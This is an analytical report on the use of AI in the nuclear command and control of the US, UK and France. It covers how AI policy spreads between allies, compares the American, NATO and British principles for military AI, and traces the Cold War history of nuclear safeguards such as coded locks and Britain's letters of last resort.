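# Alliance Coordination and the Spread of Policy on Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control

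## Nuclear command and control, the uses of AI in it, and the three allied arsenals

The United States, the United Kingdom and France are the three members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) with nuclear weapons of their own. In August 2022 they jointly promised to keep "human control and involvement" in the actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use those weapons. The promise may look like an American policy that two allies adopted, because the United States has by far the largest arsenal and had published rules on autonomous weapons ten years earlier.

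When the strongest nuclear power in an alliance sets a rule on artificial intelligence (AI), it is hard to tell whether its nuclear allies follow its lead. Matching wording is weak evidence that they do, because three governments that face the same technology and fear the same accident could arrive at the same sentence independently. Dates, drafts and votes are better evidence. The best evidence would be a list of what each state has installed in its command posts, but that is mostly secret. Governments have published promises and some doctrine, and analysts have to infer the rest.

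The 2022 promise covers informing a decision as well as making one, so its scope depends on everything that happens before a leader gives an order. The system involved is called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which leaders learn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders.

### From a warning to an order

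This account follows the American system, because Washington publishes more about it than London or Paris does about theirs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, explains that US doctrine separates the authority from the machinery. Nuclear command and control is the President's exercise of authority, and it includes five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces after a decision. NC3 is the means for doing all this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Shanahan says more than 100 belong to the Air Force alone.

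Nuclear command and control has used software since the Cold War, and the term AI now covers two very different kinds of it. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, distinguishes rule-based automation from machine learning. In rule-based automation, engineers specify in advance what the machine does for each input, so it works well when inputs are predictable but badly when they fall outside the rules. Cold War planners used it for launch-order logistics, missile targeting and guidance, and parts of early warning. Machine-learning software finds correlations in training data, and deep learning, the newest branch, does so through many layers of artificial neurons. Such models can handle far messier data, but they can also give false answers with high confidence, and their makers often cannot trace how they reached them. In early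 2025, Saltini judged these models unfit for nuclear decision-making. They have improved a great deal since, but that improvement doesn't show how they would perform in a nuclear crisis.

Early-warning systems first detect a missile launch with infrared satellites, which see the heat of the engine, and later with radars, which pick up the missile itself. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), the yearly survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a rule in both the United States and Russia that two independent methods must detect an attack before anyone authorises retaliation. It also quotes a 2025 Pentagon estimate that China's newer satellites take 90 seconds to detect a missile and three to four minutes to alert a command centre.

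American warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026). Machine learning would add to these systems. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Agahi describes two further possibilities. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or it could look for odd sensor readings that point to a broken instrument. The second use may be more valuable, because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Any machine-learning classifier for missile warning would have to be trained on data from tests, space launches and simulations,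 because no state has ever recorded a real nuclear missile attack.

**Intelligence fusion.** A track on a screen means little without other information, such as whether the adversary has moved its mobile launchers or whether a war is under way. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Saltini adds another use, searching satellite imagery for signs of a coming launch. Agahi cautions that software may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political context that would show whether it is a threat. Two independent sensors also protect against error because a fault in one seldom appears in the other, and using a single model to process both streams would remove some of that protection.

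AI systems outside NC3 can influence this step, and Shanahan considers that influence "all but certain". An image-recognition model built for conventional targeting, or a chatbot that an analyst used to draft an assessment, can shape what a leader believes without anyone in the nuclear chain knowing. He wants American leaders to require disclosure of any generative AI used to produce an assessment that supports nuclear options.

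**Planning and advice.** If the warning holds up, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and other advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on nuclear command. They discuss options that military planners mostly prepared long before. They may have only minutes if they are to launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land. In other crises, leaders could deliberate for days or weeks. Machine learning could compare courses of action at this stage or update a plan as forces move. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping it subordinate to human authority.

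In American practice, the President alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, and software has no part in the decision. The President needs no agreement from military advisers or Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), and the advisers must transmit and carry out the order. General John Hyten, who went on to lead Strategic Command, told senators in 2016 that his job would be to give advice and that the authority to order a launch lay with the President.

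**Communications and execution.** The order then has to reach submarines, bombers and missile crews, possibly through jamming, cyberattack or nuclear explosions. The same links must also block false orders. The Congressional Research Service describes NC3 as a means both to authorise use and "to prevent unauthorized or accidental use". Cybersecurity is the only use of AI in this part of the chain that recent commentary names specifically. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions that this work continues even though nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work. Guidance in the missiles and aircraft has been automatic for decades. Kristensen and Korda list predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring of the forces as likely uses for newer AI. No published account describes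 any of the three states giving a machine-learning system the power to launch.

Analysts appear to disagree about how much AI is already used in NC3. Shanahan stated in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. The same article quotes Cotton's testimony, which is consistent with that statement only if "directly" has a very narrow meaning. Kristensen and Korda, citing a 2023 study by the American research organisation CNA, write that AI and machine learning clearly contribute to the development and operation of many NC3 systems now. They report only as "assumed" that the software mostly does support work and stays out of launch authority, targeting and crisis advice. That assumption is reasonable, but it rests on very little published evidence and concerns the part of the chain where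 an error would matter most.

### In the loop, on the loop, and decision support

Governments usually describe their safeguard as a "human in the loop", a phrase that came into nuclear policy from the debate on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* attributes to the US Defense Department a 2012 definition under which a weapon must "require human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". But the directive that the department issued that year contains neither that wording nor the phrase "in the loop".

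The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets "that have been selected by a human operator". This is the nearest official wording for a human in the loop, where the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. The nearest term for a human on the loop is a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", which selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator keeps the ability "to intervene and terminate engagements". A typical example is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The department allowed such weapons for local defence against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select people as targets, and required approval from three senior officials for anything beyond the listed uses. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the directive in January of that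 year. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new version kept the definition of an autonomous weapon but dropped the word "human" before "operator".

Two details of the 2012 directive matter for nuclear policy. First, a weapon could count as semi-autonomous even if software found, identified and ranked the targets and timed the shot, as long as a person decided which targets to engage. A human in the loop was therefore always compatible with a machine doing nearly all the preparatory work. Second, the directive excluded unarmed, unmanned platforms, and its glossary counts spacecraft as platforms. It therefore did not cover warning satellites, even though nuclear decisions depend on them and the nuclear debate took its vocabulary from the directive.

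Most of the AI uses along the chain from sensor to order are decision support, meaning software that filters, summarises or ranks information and options for a human who decides. All of it keeps the human in the loop. A President who reads a machine's summary and then gives an order has authorised the launch by any of these definitions, even if the summary was wrong. People under stress and short of time also tend to trust machines too much, which is known as automation bias, and Saltini warns that fast systems could turn operators into onlookers. According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and as of July 2026 the major ones were not in active talks about how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice.

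### The three arsenals

The figures here are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026, and such estimates are getting harder to make. The New START treaty, under which the United States and Russia exchanged data on their strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Britain stopped disclosing its numbers in 2021, and France announced in March 2026 that it would do the same.

| January 2026 | United States | United Kingdom | France |
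|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads with operational forces | 1,770 | 120 | 280 |
| Warheads in storage | 1,930 | 105 | 10 |
| Total stockpile | 3,700 | 225 | 290 |
| Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | none or negligible | 80 |
| Ballistic-missile submarines | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 | none | none |
| Nuclear-capable aircraft | 65 bombers, plus fighters | none | about 50 fighters |

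The United States is the only one of the three with missiles in silos. These are the weapons that most need fast warning, because an enemy who strikes first could destroy them before they launch. The President alone can order nuclear use. The United States belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group, the NATO body in which every member except France discusses nuclear policy, and it supplies the bombs for NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 100 to 120 American B61-12 bombs are at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain. American forces keep custody of the bombs, but the host countries would provide the aircraft and pilots to deliver some of them.

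Britain's nuclear weapons are all carried by its four submarines, one of which is always at sea with about 40 warheads aboard. The Prime Minister alone can authorise their use, without American agreement. The hardware is less independent of the United States. Britain has bought the right to 58 Trident missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, and its Holbrook warhead is a modified American design. It is replacing the Holbrook with a warhead whose outer shell it is developing in parallel with an American one. Britain commits its nuclear forces to the defence of NATO and sits in the Nuclear Planning Group. In June 2025 it announced that it would buy 12 American F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear-sharing mission, which would give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role in the early 2030s for the first time since 1998. If those aircraft carry American bombs on the usual terms, Britain will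 need American authorisation to use them, which it does not need for the warheads on its submarines. The government has also raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260.

France also has submarines, as well as about 40 land-based and 10 carrier-based Rafale fighters that can carry a nuclear cruise missile. Its missiles and warheads are its own, and the President of the Republic gives the order to use them. France is a full member of NATO but chooses to stay out of the Nuclear Planning Group, so American officials meet British but not French colleagues in the alliance's regular forum for nuclear policy. President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2025 that two more nuclear-capable Rafale squadrons would go to the air base at Luxeuil by 2035, and a year later that the number of French warheads would grow. In 2025 France and Britain agreed that their nuclear forces "can be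 coordinated", the first time France had publicly committed itself to coordinate its nuclear forces with anyone.

### Why one ally's software matters to the others

An ally has reason to care about another's nuclear command and control even if it never touches the other's equipment, because it could suffer as much from a mistaken launch as the state that made the mistake. If a faulty warning led one of the three to launch at Russia, Moscow would have minutes to work out who had fired and whether the others would join in. British Trident missiles are identical to American ones, so Moscow might not be able to tell which country was behind a single launch from the Atlantic. The bases that store American bombs in Europe would be obvious targets in any retaliation.

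The other reason is extended deterrence, a nuclear state's promise to defend its allies, if necessary with nuclear weapons. About thirty NATO members have no nuclear weapons and rely on such a promise. They must trust the guarantor's judgement, and can fear either that it will act on an attack that isn't happening or that it will fail to act on one that is. Badly designed decision support could cause either error. Shanahan observes that the mere perception of AI in a state's nuclear command, or of weaker human oversight there, could be destabilising among rivals. The same perception could unsettle allies at an already difficult time. Kristensen and Korda report significant concern in 2025 about the reliability of the British–American nuclear partnership under President Donald Trump's second administration, and they treat closer British–French coordination as partly a response to that administration's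 actions and rhetoric.

Britain is tied even more closely to the American early-warning system, because one of its radars is at Fylingdales in Yorkshire. Saltini reports that Cotton, arguing for AI in NC3, cited faster data sharing and integration with allies as benefits. If that happens, a Prime Minister could receive a warning that an American model had already filtered, whatever rules Britain had set for its own software.

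## How a policy passes from one ally to another

A shared radar can bring an American AI model into a British decision without anyone in London choosing the model. A policy usually spreads more slowly, because a government has to decide to adopt it. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's choice changes the likelihood that another will make a similar one.

In their introduction to a set of studies on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) test this idea against the assumption that each government decides independently. A shock that reaches every country, such as a change in world prices, can lead governments to adopt similar policies without influencing one another. The arrival of machine learning is such a shock. Gilardi (2016) likewise distinguishes convergence, the degree to which policies grow alike, from diffusion.

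### Learning, emulation, competition and coercion

Simmons and colleagues describe four mechanisms of diffusion. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, looked for the same four in the antismoking rules of the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000, and found evidence for all of them. Neither study concerns weapons, so applying their findings to nuclear forces is an extrapolation.

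Policy spreads through learning when one government tries a policy, others observe the results, and their officials revise their beliefs about what works. Ideally, they do this by Bayesian updating, in which new evidence raises an official's confidence in the hypotheses that made it more likely. Mistaken nuclear launches are so rare that their absence is very weak evidence that a safety rule works. Suppose a rule on AI halves the yearly chance of a mistaken launch, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Ten years without a mistaken launch are then 99.5% likely if the rule works and 99.0% likely if it does nothing. An official who began with 50% confidence in the rule would end the decade at about 50.1%. Nuclear allies would therefore have to learn from exercises, test results and near misses, and learning should work best between states that share this material.

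Real officials also learn selectively. One study that Simmons and colleagues introduce found that rich countries acted on evidence that a smaller public sector helped growth but heavily discounted evidence that a bigger one did.

Emulation depends more on who adopted a policy than on what the policy achieved. Shipan and Volden, who call it imitation, compare it to a child jumping off a garage roof because an older brother did. A leading state or a community of experts defines what a responsible government does, and governments that see themselves as peers adopt the policy to appear responsible too. They may not change their practice. Simmons and colleagues cite a study in which many countries ratified welfare treaties, but ratification raised welfare spending only in developed countries. In nuclear policy, emulation would produce similar declarations soon after a prominent American one, with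 no visible change in equipment or procedure. The effect should also fade, since imitation was the shortest-lived of the four mechanisms among the American cities.

Competition spreads a policy when one government adopts it and its competitors, who begin to lose investment or exports, follow even if they preferred their old rules. Simmons and colleagues point out that this explanation assumes nearly perfect information about who competes with whom and what each change costs. Nuclear planners know far less about other states' software, but fear of falling behind may be enough to make them follow.

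That fear mostly encourages faster adoption. After the White House told US national security agencies in 2024 to speed up their use of AI, The Japan Times (2024) reported that other countries were expected to feel pressure to give their own agencies the same tools. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* describes Britain as "second only to the US among Allies" in its readiness to lead the change. Competition could spread a rule of restraint only if following it brought some advantage, for example if common safeguards made it easier for allies to pool data.

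Coercion requires a powerful state that wants a policy, a weaker one that would otherwise not adopt it, and some means of pressure. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) counts promises of aid as coercion, along with threats of sanctions. Simmons and colleagues argue that to prove coercion, one must name the coercer, show that it supported the policy and trace the channel it used. They also describe softer forms, in which a powerful state's rule becomes the obvious one for others to coordinate on, or the state changes their situation so much that they have little choice but to follow, even if nobody intended to pressure them.

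Among the three allied nuclear states, the United States should find it easier to coerce the ally that depends on it more. Britain relies on American missiles and France does not, so a rule that the United States imposed should appear in British policy first and in French policy later or never.

### Joint drafting and shared equipment

Two other channels matter in an alliance. One is joint drafting, in which several governments write a single text. Allies do this often, although Simmons and colleagues call diffusion "characteristically uncoordinated". The text belongs to no one government, so there is no earlier adopter for the others to follow. One government may still dominate the drafting, and comparing the joint text with what each had published before can show whether it did. A phrase that had appeared only in American documents, for example, probably came from American drafters.

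Shared equipment can spread a practice among allies without any policy. A state that buys another's planning software, or relies on its warning data, also takes on the choices made by the other state's engineers. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, explains why dependence on data may grow. Image-recognition models need large quantities of raw data, but states prefer to share finished reports because raw files reveal what their sensors can and cannot do. An ally without enough data of its own may have to accept a model that someone else trained. Faulty or poisoned data from one member can spread errors through the alliance's operations. If shared equipment matters in nuclear forces, British practice should change when American systems are upgraded, and French practice should hardly change.

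### Fear of abandonment and fear of entrapment

Governments also adopt an ally's policy to manage the alliance itself. According to Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), a state that holds back support from an ally risks abandonment, because the neglected ally may renege on its own obligations. Firm support risks entrapment, because the ally may grow bolder and drag the state into a conflict. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. Snyder credits both terms to a 1981 book by Michael Mandelbaum. He adds that dependence in NATO was lopsided, because the Europeans relied directly on the United States for their defence, while the United States relied on them only indirectly, through its interest in containing Soviet power.

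AI in nuclear command could feed an ally's fears of both entrapment and abandonment. A British or French government that worried about faulty American software pulling it into a nuclear war would want a public American rule on human control. If it worried instead that Washington was losing interest in Europe, it might copy American policy to show that it was still a close partner. If Washington moved to loosen its rules, an ally that feared abandonment would have reason to follow, while one that feared entrapment would have reason to keep its own rules and press Washington to do the same.

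Scholars disagree about how often entrapment happens. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* found no case in which the United States fought a war for an ally that its own commitment had emboldened. Concern for its reputation or for its allies' interests did contribute to its wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. But the United States is the strongest ally, and can choose its commitments more freely than Britain or France could in a European war. The danger also looks different when nuclear weapons are involved. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* gives the example of the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. Washington had kept its commitment vague so that Taipei could not drag it into a war, but the Chinese shelling of Quemoy and Matsu exposed the limits of that approach.

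Lin-Greenberg argues that AI strains allied decision-making in three ways. Faster detection and faster weapons leave less time for consultation. Opaque systems can divide allies that trust them to different degrees; in a 2018 survey, 21% of Canadians, 25% of Americans and 43% of Turks said they trusted AI. Adversaries could also fake a recording of an allied leader questioning the alliance, which would increase fears of abandonment during a crisis.

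One remedy in Lin-Greenberg's article is to let lower-ranking commanders act without waiting for political approval, as NATO considered doing for missile defence. This would suit nuclear weapons poorly, because all three allied nuclear states reserve the decision to use them to a single leader. If time ran short, leaders would probably drop consultation with allies first. Lin-Greenberg leaves nuclear deterrence to later research, but gives a reason to doubt that influence always flows from the strongest ally. Estonia, a small military power, used its expertise in cyber warfare to take a leading role in NATO's cyber doctrine, and a state that mastered military AI early could gain similar influence.

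### Four tests for influence

Shipan and Volden observe that all four mechanisms usually make a government more likely to adopt what its neighbours have adopted, so the mechanism responsible cannot be identified from the order of adoption alone. They could compare hundreds of cities, but there are only three allied nuclear states. Four tests can still help with the more basic problem of distinguishing diffusion from independent agreement.

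- **Who moved first?** A policy can influence only what comes after it. The date when drafting began matters as well as the date of publication, because a government may have settled its position long before announcing it.
- **Do the texts share wording?** Words such as "responsible" prove little. Unusual phrases, clauses in the same order and identical omissions are much harder to put down to chance.
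- **Is there a record of contact?** Meetings, exchanges of staff and comments on drafts show that influence was possible. Allies talk constantly, so contact alone is weak evidence.
- **Did the follower accept a cost or change course?** A government that gives up a capability or reverses a stated position has probably responded to something outside its own earlier preferences. This is the most demanding test, and an ally that already agreed would fail it even if it copied the text.

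### The American, NATO and British principles on military AI

General principles for military AI are a convenient case for trying these tests, because the American, NATO and British versions are all public. None of the principles mentions nuclear weapons, but each set is broad enough to cover them.

The US Department of Defense adopted five principles for AI in February 2020, on the recommendation of the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body. The department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was to coordinate their use, and JAIC's *A Closer Look* gives the official wording. NATO defence ministers agreed the alliance's AI strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021), and NATO's summary of it lists six principles. The UK Ministry of Defence published Britain's five principles in June 2022 in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022).

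| Subject | United States, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | United Kingdom, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | No separate principle | *Lawfulness*: AI must comply with national and international law | No separate principle; the preamble makes existing law the foundation |
| Responsibility | *Responsible*: staff use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible | *Responsibility and Accountability*: the same phrase, plus "clear human responsibility" | *Responsibility*: clear human responsibility, with defined means of human control |
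| Understanding | *Traceable*: "relevant personnel" have an appropriate understanding, and methods are auditable | *Explainability and Traceability*: AI is "appropriately understandable and transparent" | *Understanding*: "relevant individuals" appropriately understand systems and their outputs |
| Reliability | *Reliable*: "explicit, well-defined uses", with testing throughout the life cycle | *Reliability*: "explicit, well-defined use cases", with testing throughout the life cycle and certification | *Reliability*: systems are "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" |
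| Unintended behaviour | *Governable*: ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate the system | *Governability*: much the same, plus "appropriate human-machine interaction" | No separate principle |
| Bias | *Equitable*: "deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias | *Bias Mitigation*: "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias | *Bias and Harm Mitigation*: proactive steps against unintended bias and other harms |
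| Effects on people | No separate principle | No separate principle | *Human-Centricity*: assessment of all effects on people, including military targets |

The American principles came out 20 months before NATO's and 28 months before Britain's. The order of the other two is less clear than their publication dates suggest. The British ministry had help from a government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), and CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) dates the start of their joint work to about 18 months before publication, near the end of 2020. Britain was therefore preparing its principles while NATO was still preparing its own, and ideas could have passed in either direction.

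**Shared wording.** The American and NATO texts are too similar for coincidence. Besides sharing the phrases in the table, both list the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" just before the ability to shut a system down. Both also require "testing and assurance" within a system's defined uses and across its "entire" life cycle.

The omissions shared by the Pentagon's and NATO's principles are even stronger evidence of borrowing. Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that the Defense Innovation Board had recommended "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The Pentagon removed the words about humans, automation and escalation, and NATO's clause on shutting systems down also lacks them, so NATO's drafters very probably worked from the Pentagon's final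 version. The word "escalatory" may have been the most relevant one in the draft for nuclear forces.

The British text shares much less. Its "relevant individuals" resemble the American "relevant personnel", and its principle on bias has almost the same name as NATO's. But the ministry added a principle on human effects and wrote human control into its principle on responsibility. The American and NATO texts both explicitly require a way to disengage or deactivate a system, but none of the five British principles does.

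Shanahan, then director of the JAIC, said in February 2020 that talks with European allies had revealed "much in common" on ethical principles. This is evidence that policy could pass between allies through such talks, but they may have already agreed beforehand. NATO acknowledges that it based its principles partly on "Allied approaches" and that some allies already had their own. CDEI says the British framework "aims to harmonise with the approaches taken by allies". An exchange officer at the JAIC also sat on the panel that advised the British ministry, though in a personal capacity.

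Much of the recorded input to the British principles came from outside government. The ministry and CDEI consulted more than 100 experts from around the world. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, commented on drafts of the accompanying AI strategy.

The published record shows no sign that pressure from allies led NATO or Britain to take on a burden or change course. NATO described its principles as based on "existing and widely accepted" commitments that it already followed. Britain has made some effort to apply its own principles. UK Ministry of Defence guidance makes senior officers responsible for ensuring that their organisations address each one, but no public evidence shows that an ally asked for this arrangement. NATO's principles already covered Britain when the ministry published its own version, which suggests that the ministry wanted more than the common baseline.

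NATO's principles are therefore a strong case of diffusion in wording. They adopted American language, though the United States, as a member, helped to agree the text. That language also reached France through its NATO membership. American influence on the British principles was looser at most. The ministry wanted to be compatible with its allies and had a link to the American programme, but it wrote a noticeably different text. There is no evidence of coercion in the record. It is harder to tell learning from emulation, because the American principles were too new to have a record of making military systems safer.

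British policy may now move closer to NATO's. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that in December 2025 the ministry was revising its approach and saw a chance to reaffirm its ethical principles. Panel members suggested that the new document might stress interoperability with NATO's principles. Allies also discuss responsible use in NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, so future changes will be harder to trace to any one government.

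### What secrecy hides

The main objection to these tests is that they cover only what governments choose to publish. Officials discuss nuclear command in classified channels, and a British statement that seems to follow an American one may be based on a secret British paper that predates both. The problem affects even the general principles. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that NATO released only a summary of its 2021 strategy, so outsiders cannot compare the whole text with American documents.

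Secrecy also distorts the record in predictable ways. Because Washington is more open than its allies, it can look like the source of an idea that an ally had first. When allies meet in secret, their agreement looks more independent than it was. Governments also publish declarations much more readily than procedures, so the evidence will tend to show matching words and no visible change in practice, which looks like emulation.

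Distinctive wording shared by two allies is good evidence of a connection, although an earlier unpublished draft could mean that the influence ran the other way. A lack of recorded contact is only weak evidence that the allies did not consult each other. Politically difficult public acts, such as voting against an ally or reversing a stated position, deserve the most weight because a government has to defend them whatever it has agreed in private. Comparing texts cannot show how allies use AI software in practice. Two allies can publish the same sentence about human control while their command posts use AI quite differently.

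## What allies shared and withheld before AI, 1958–2011

Older nuclear controls are easier to study than AI because archives have opened and former officials have talked. These sources show which safeguards allies installed, as well as what they promised. The most revealing safeguard is a coded lock that the United States began fitting to its warheads in Europe in the 1960s.

### What Britain bought and what it kept

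The United States and Britain signed their Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958. Under the agreement (United Nations, *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense*, 1959), the two governments decide jointly what to exchange on defence plans, training, enemy capabilities and delivery systems. But the government that holds a weapon-design secret decides, after consultation, whether the other needs it to improve its weapons. The agreement also allowed Britain to buy one complete submarine reactor, and fuel for it for ten years.

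The agreement forbade any transfer of weapons. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told Parliament, in Hansard's *United Kingdom and USA (Atomic Energy)* (1958), that American law still ruled out handing over complete weapons or their nuclear components. An amendment the next year allowed Britain to buy non-nuclear parts and the two countries to exchange nuclear materials, according to Hansard's *Atomic Energy (Anglo-American Agreement)*.

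The 1958 agreement makes each side responsible for how it uses the other's information and equipment, and limits that use to defence plans "in the mutual interests of the two countries". It gives Washington no say over the firing of a British weapon, but Washington could share less. A British government paper in NonPro Archive's *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (2024) records that the United States withdrew all but basic technical support between 1963 and 1971, when Britain was not testing weapons, and restored the exchanges after testing resumed. According to the paper, Britain's success with the Chevaline warhead, an upgrade completed without American help, opened the way to Trident's nuclear secrets.

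The second agreement followed President John F. Kennedy's 1962 cancellation of Skybolt, an American air-launched missile that Britain had planned to carry on its bombers. Kennedy offered the submarine-launched Polaris instead. The UK government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963) lists what Britain would buy: missiles "less warheads", launching gear, navigation systems, fire-control systems, manuals and training. Britain would build the submarines and the warheads. Each government would offer the other its later modifications, and a joint group would meet about every three months. In 1982 the two governments extended the arrangement to Trident II, the present missile, as set out in the UK government's *Acquisition by the United Kingdom of the Trident II Weapon System* (1983). Fire-control systems prepare a missile for its target and launch it, so American engineering has been part of the British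 launch sequence from the start.

Britain kept the authority to order a launch. In the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, issued at Nassau in December 1962, Macmillan promised to use the Polaris force for the defence of the Western alliance except where the British government "may decide that supreme national interests are at stake". Britain alone would make that decision, and the sales agreement, which incorporates this understanding, does not require American consent to a launch.

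### Coded locks on American warheads

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes PALs as "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls" over nuclear use. Most of the engineering is secret, but Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, has pieced together an account from open sources and marks much of it as guesswork.

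A 1961 memo that Bellovin obtained shows the basic design. Engineers would bury a small decoder deep in the weapon and run a cable from it to a socket on the outside. A switch in the decoder would interrupt the arming circuits until someone entered the right code through the socket. Anyone trying to bypass the lock would have to take the weapon apart. The earliest locks used three-digit codes, while the latest type Bellovin describes uses twelve digits. Later models shut down after too many wrong codes, and some disable the warhead if they detect tampering.

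To fire a weapon fitted with a permissive action link (PAL), a crew needs both an authenticated order, which confirms that the President has decided, and a separate code, which makes the weapon usable. A PAL therefore uses hardware to enforce a strict version of a human in the loop.

Washington worried first about its allies' access to American nuclear weapons. Shortly before Kennedy took office, a team of inspectors visited airfields in Germany and Turkey where local pilots sat in aircraft loaded with live American bombs. At the German base, the only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist with the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

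Kennedy stopped sending weapons to allied forces until plans for locks were in place, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. In May 1962 his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described four possible purposes for locks in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). A lock could stop a psychotic individual, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought the existing hardware would deal with such an individual and deter the troops, but that protection against theft needed more research.

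The narrowest option in the memo would have put locks only on the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the widest, which put them on every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, including those for American units.

The order took many years to carry out. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other (Bellovin presumes Greece and Turkey), the US Defense Secretary learned that many battlefield weapons still had no PALs and that some commanders in those countries wanted the weapons. As late as 1981, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe relied on mechanical locks. A presidential order on AI could take as long to reach every system it covers, and outsiders would be even less likely to notice the delay.

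### British letters of last resort

Britain's submarine missiles reportedly have no coded lock of the permissive action link (PAL) type, and officials were slow to discuss this. When Lord Kennet asked in Parliament whether Trident would have coded devices under exclusively British control, the government replied that it did not comment in detail on command arrangements and that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent" (Hansard, 1995). Twelve years later, the BBC reported that submarine commanders could in theory launch without a code from the Prime Minister's office, and the Ministry of Defence did not deny it. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) reports the ministry's argument that PAL-type safeguards "are not relevant" to Trident because a launch takes a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150.

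John Gower, a retired rear admiral who was the ministry's senior policy officer for British NC3, writes in *United Kingdom* (2019) that the system has no physical or electronic PALs because of the policy of last resort. Under this policy, each Prime Minister writes a letter to the commander of each missile submarine soon after taking office, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the British government. Only the Prime Minister knows what the letters contain. A commander who suspects such an attack must complete a long series of checks before opening the letter.

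The policy explains why there is no lock. If London had to transmit a code, an enemy could disarm the submarine by destroying London, and the letter would be useless. Keeping the code on board would avoid that, but the crew would again have the means to launch. Britain chose to rely more on its sailors so that an attack on the capital could not disable its deterrent. Gower adds that the Prime Minister can name deputies to decide if he or she is killed, and that the armed forces have no formal role in advising on whether to launch.

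### What NATO consultation bound allies to do

NATO's non-nuclear members worried that nuclear weapons might be exploded on their territory without anyone consulting them first. Ministers adopted the alliance's first political guidelines on the question in Athens in May 1962. The United States and Britain undertook to consult their allies before using nuclear weapons, if time and circumstances allowed. There might be almost no time to consult after a Soviet nuclear attack, but there would probably be time after a full-scale conventional attack. In a smaller conflict, the allies expected to consult first.

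The Nassau statement had also promised a multilateral NATO nuclear force, which was never built. In December 1966 the allies instead created the Nuclear Planning Group, which began work the next year. It gave West Germany and other non-nuclear members a part in planning but no ownership of the weapons.

The group's main early product was a set of provisional guidelines in 1969 on the first use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Most of these weapons were American, but Britain and West Germany wrote the main draft, an early case of joint drafting that the strongest ally did not lead. The consultation procedures of the same year gave special weight to the countries most directly affected, such as those the weapons would be fired from or used in.

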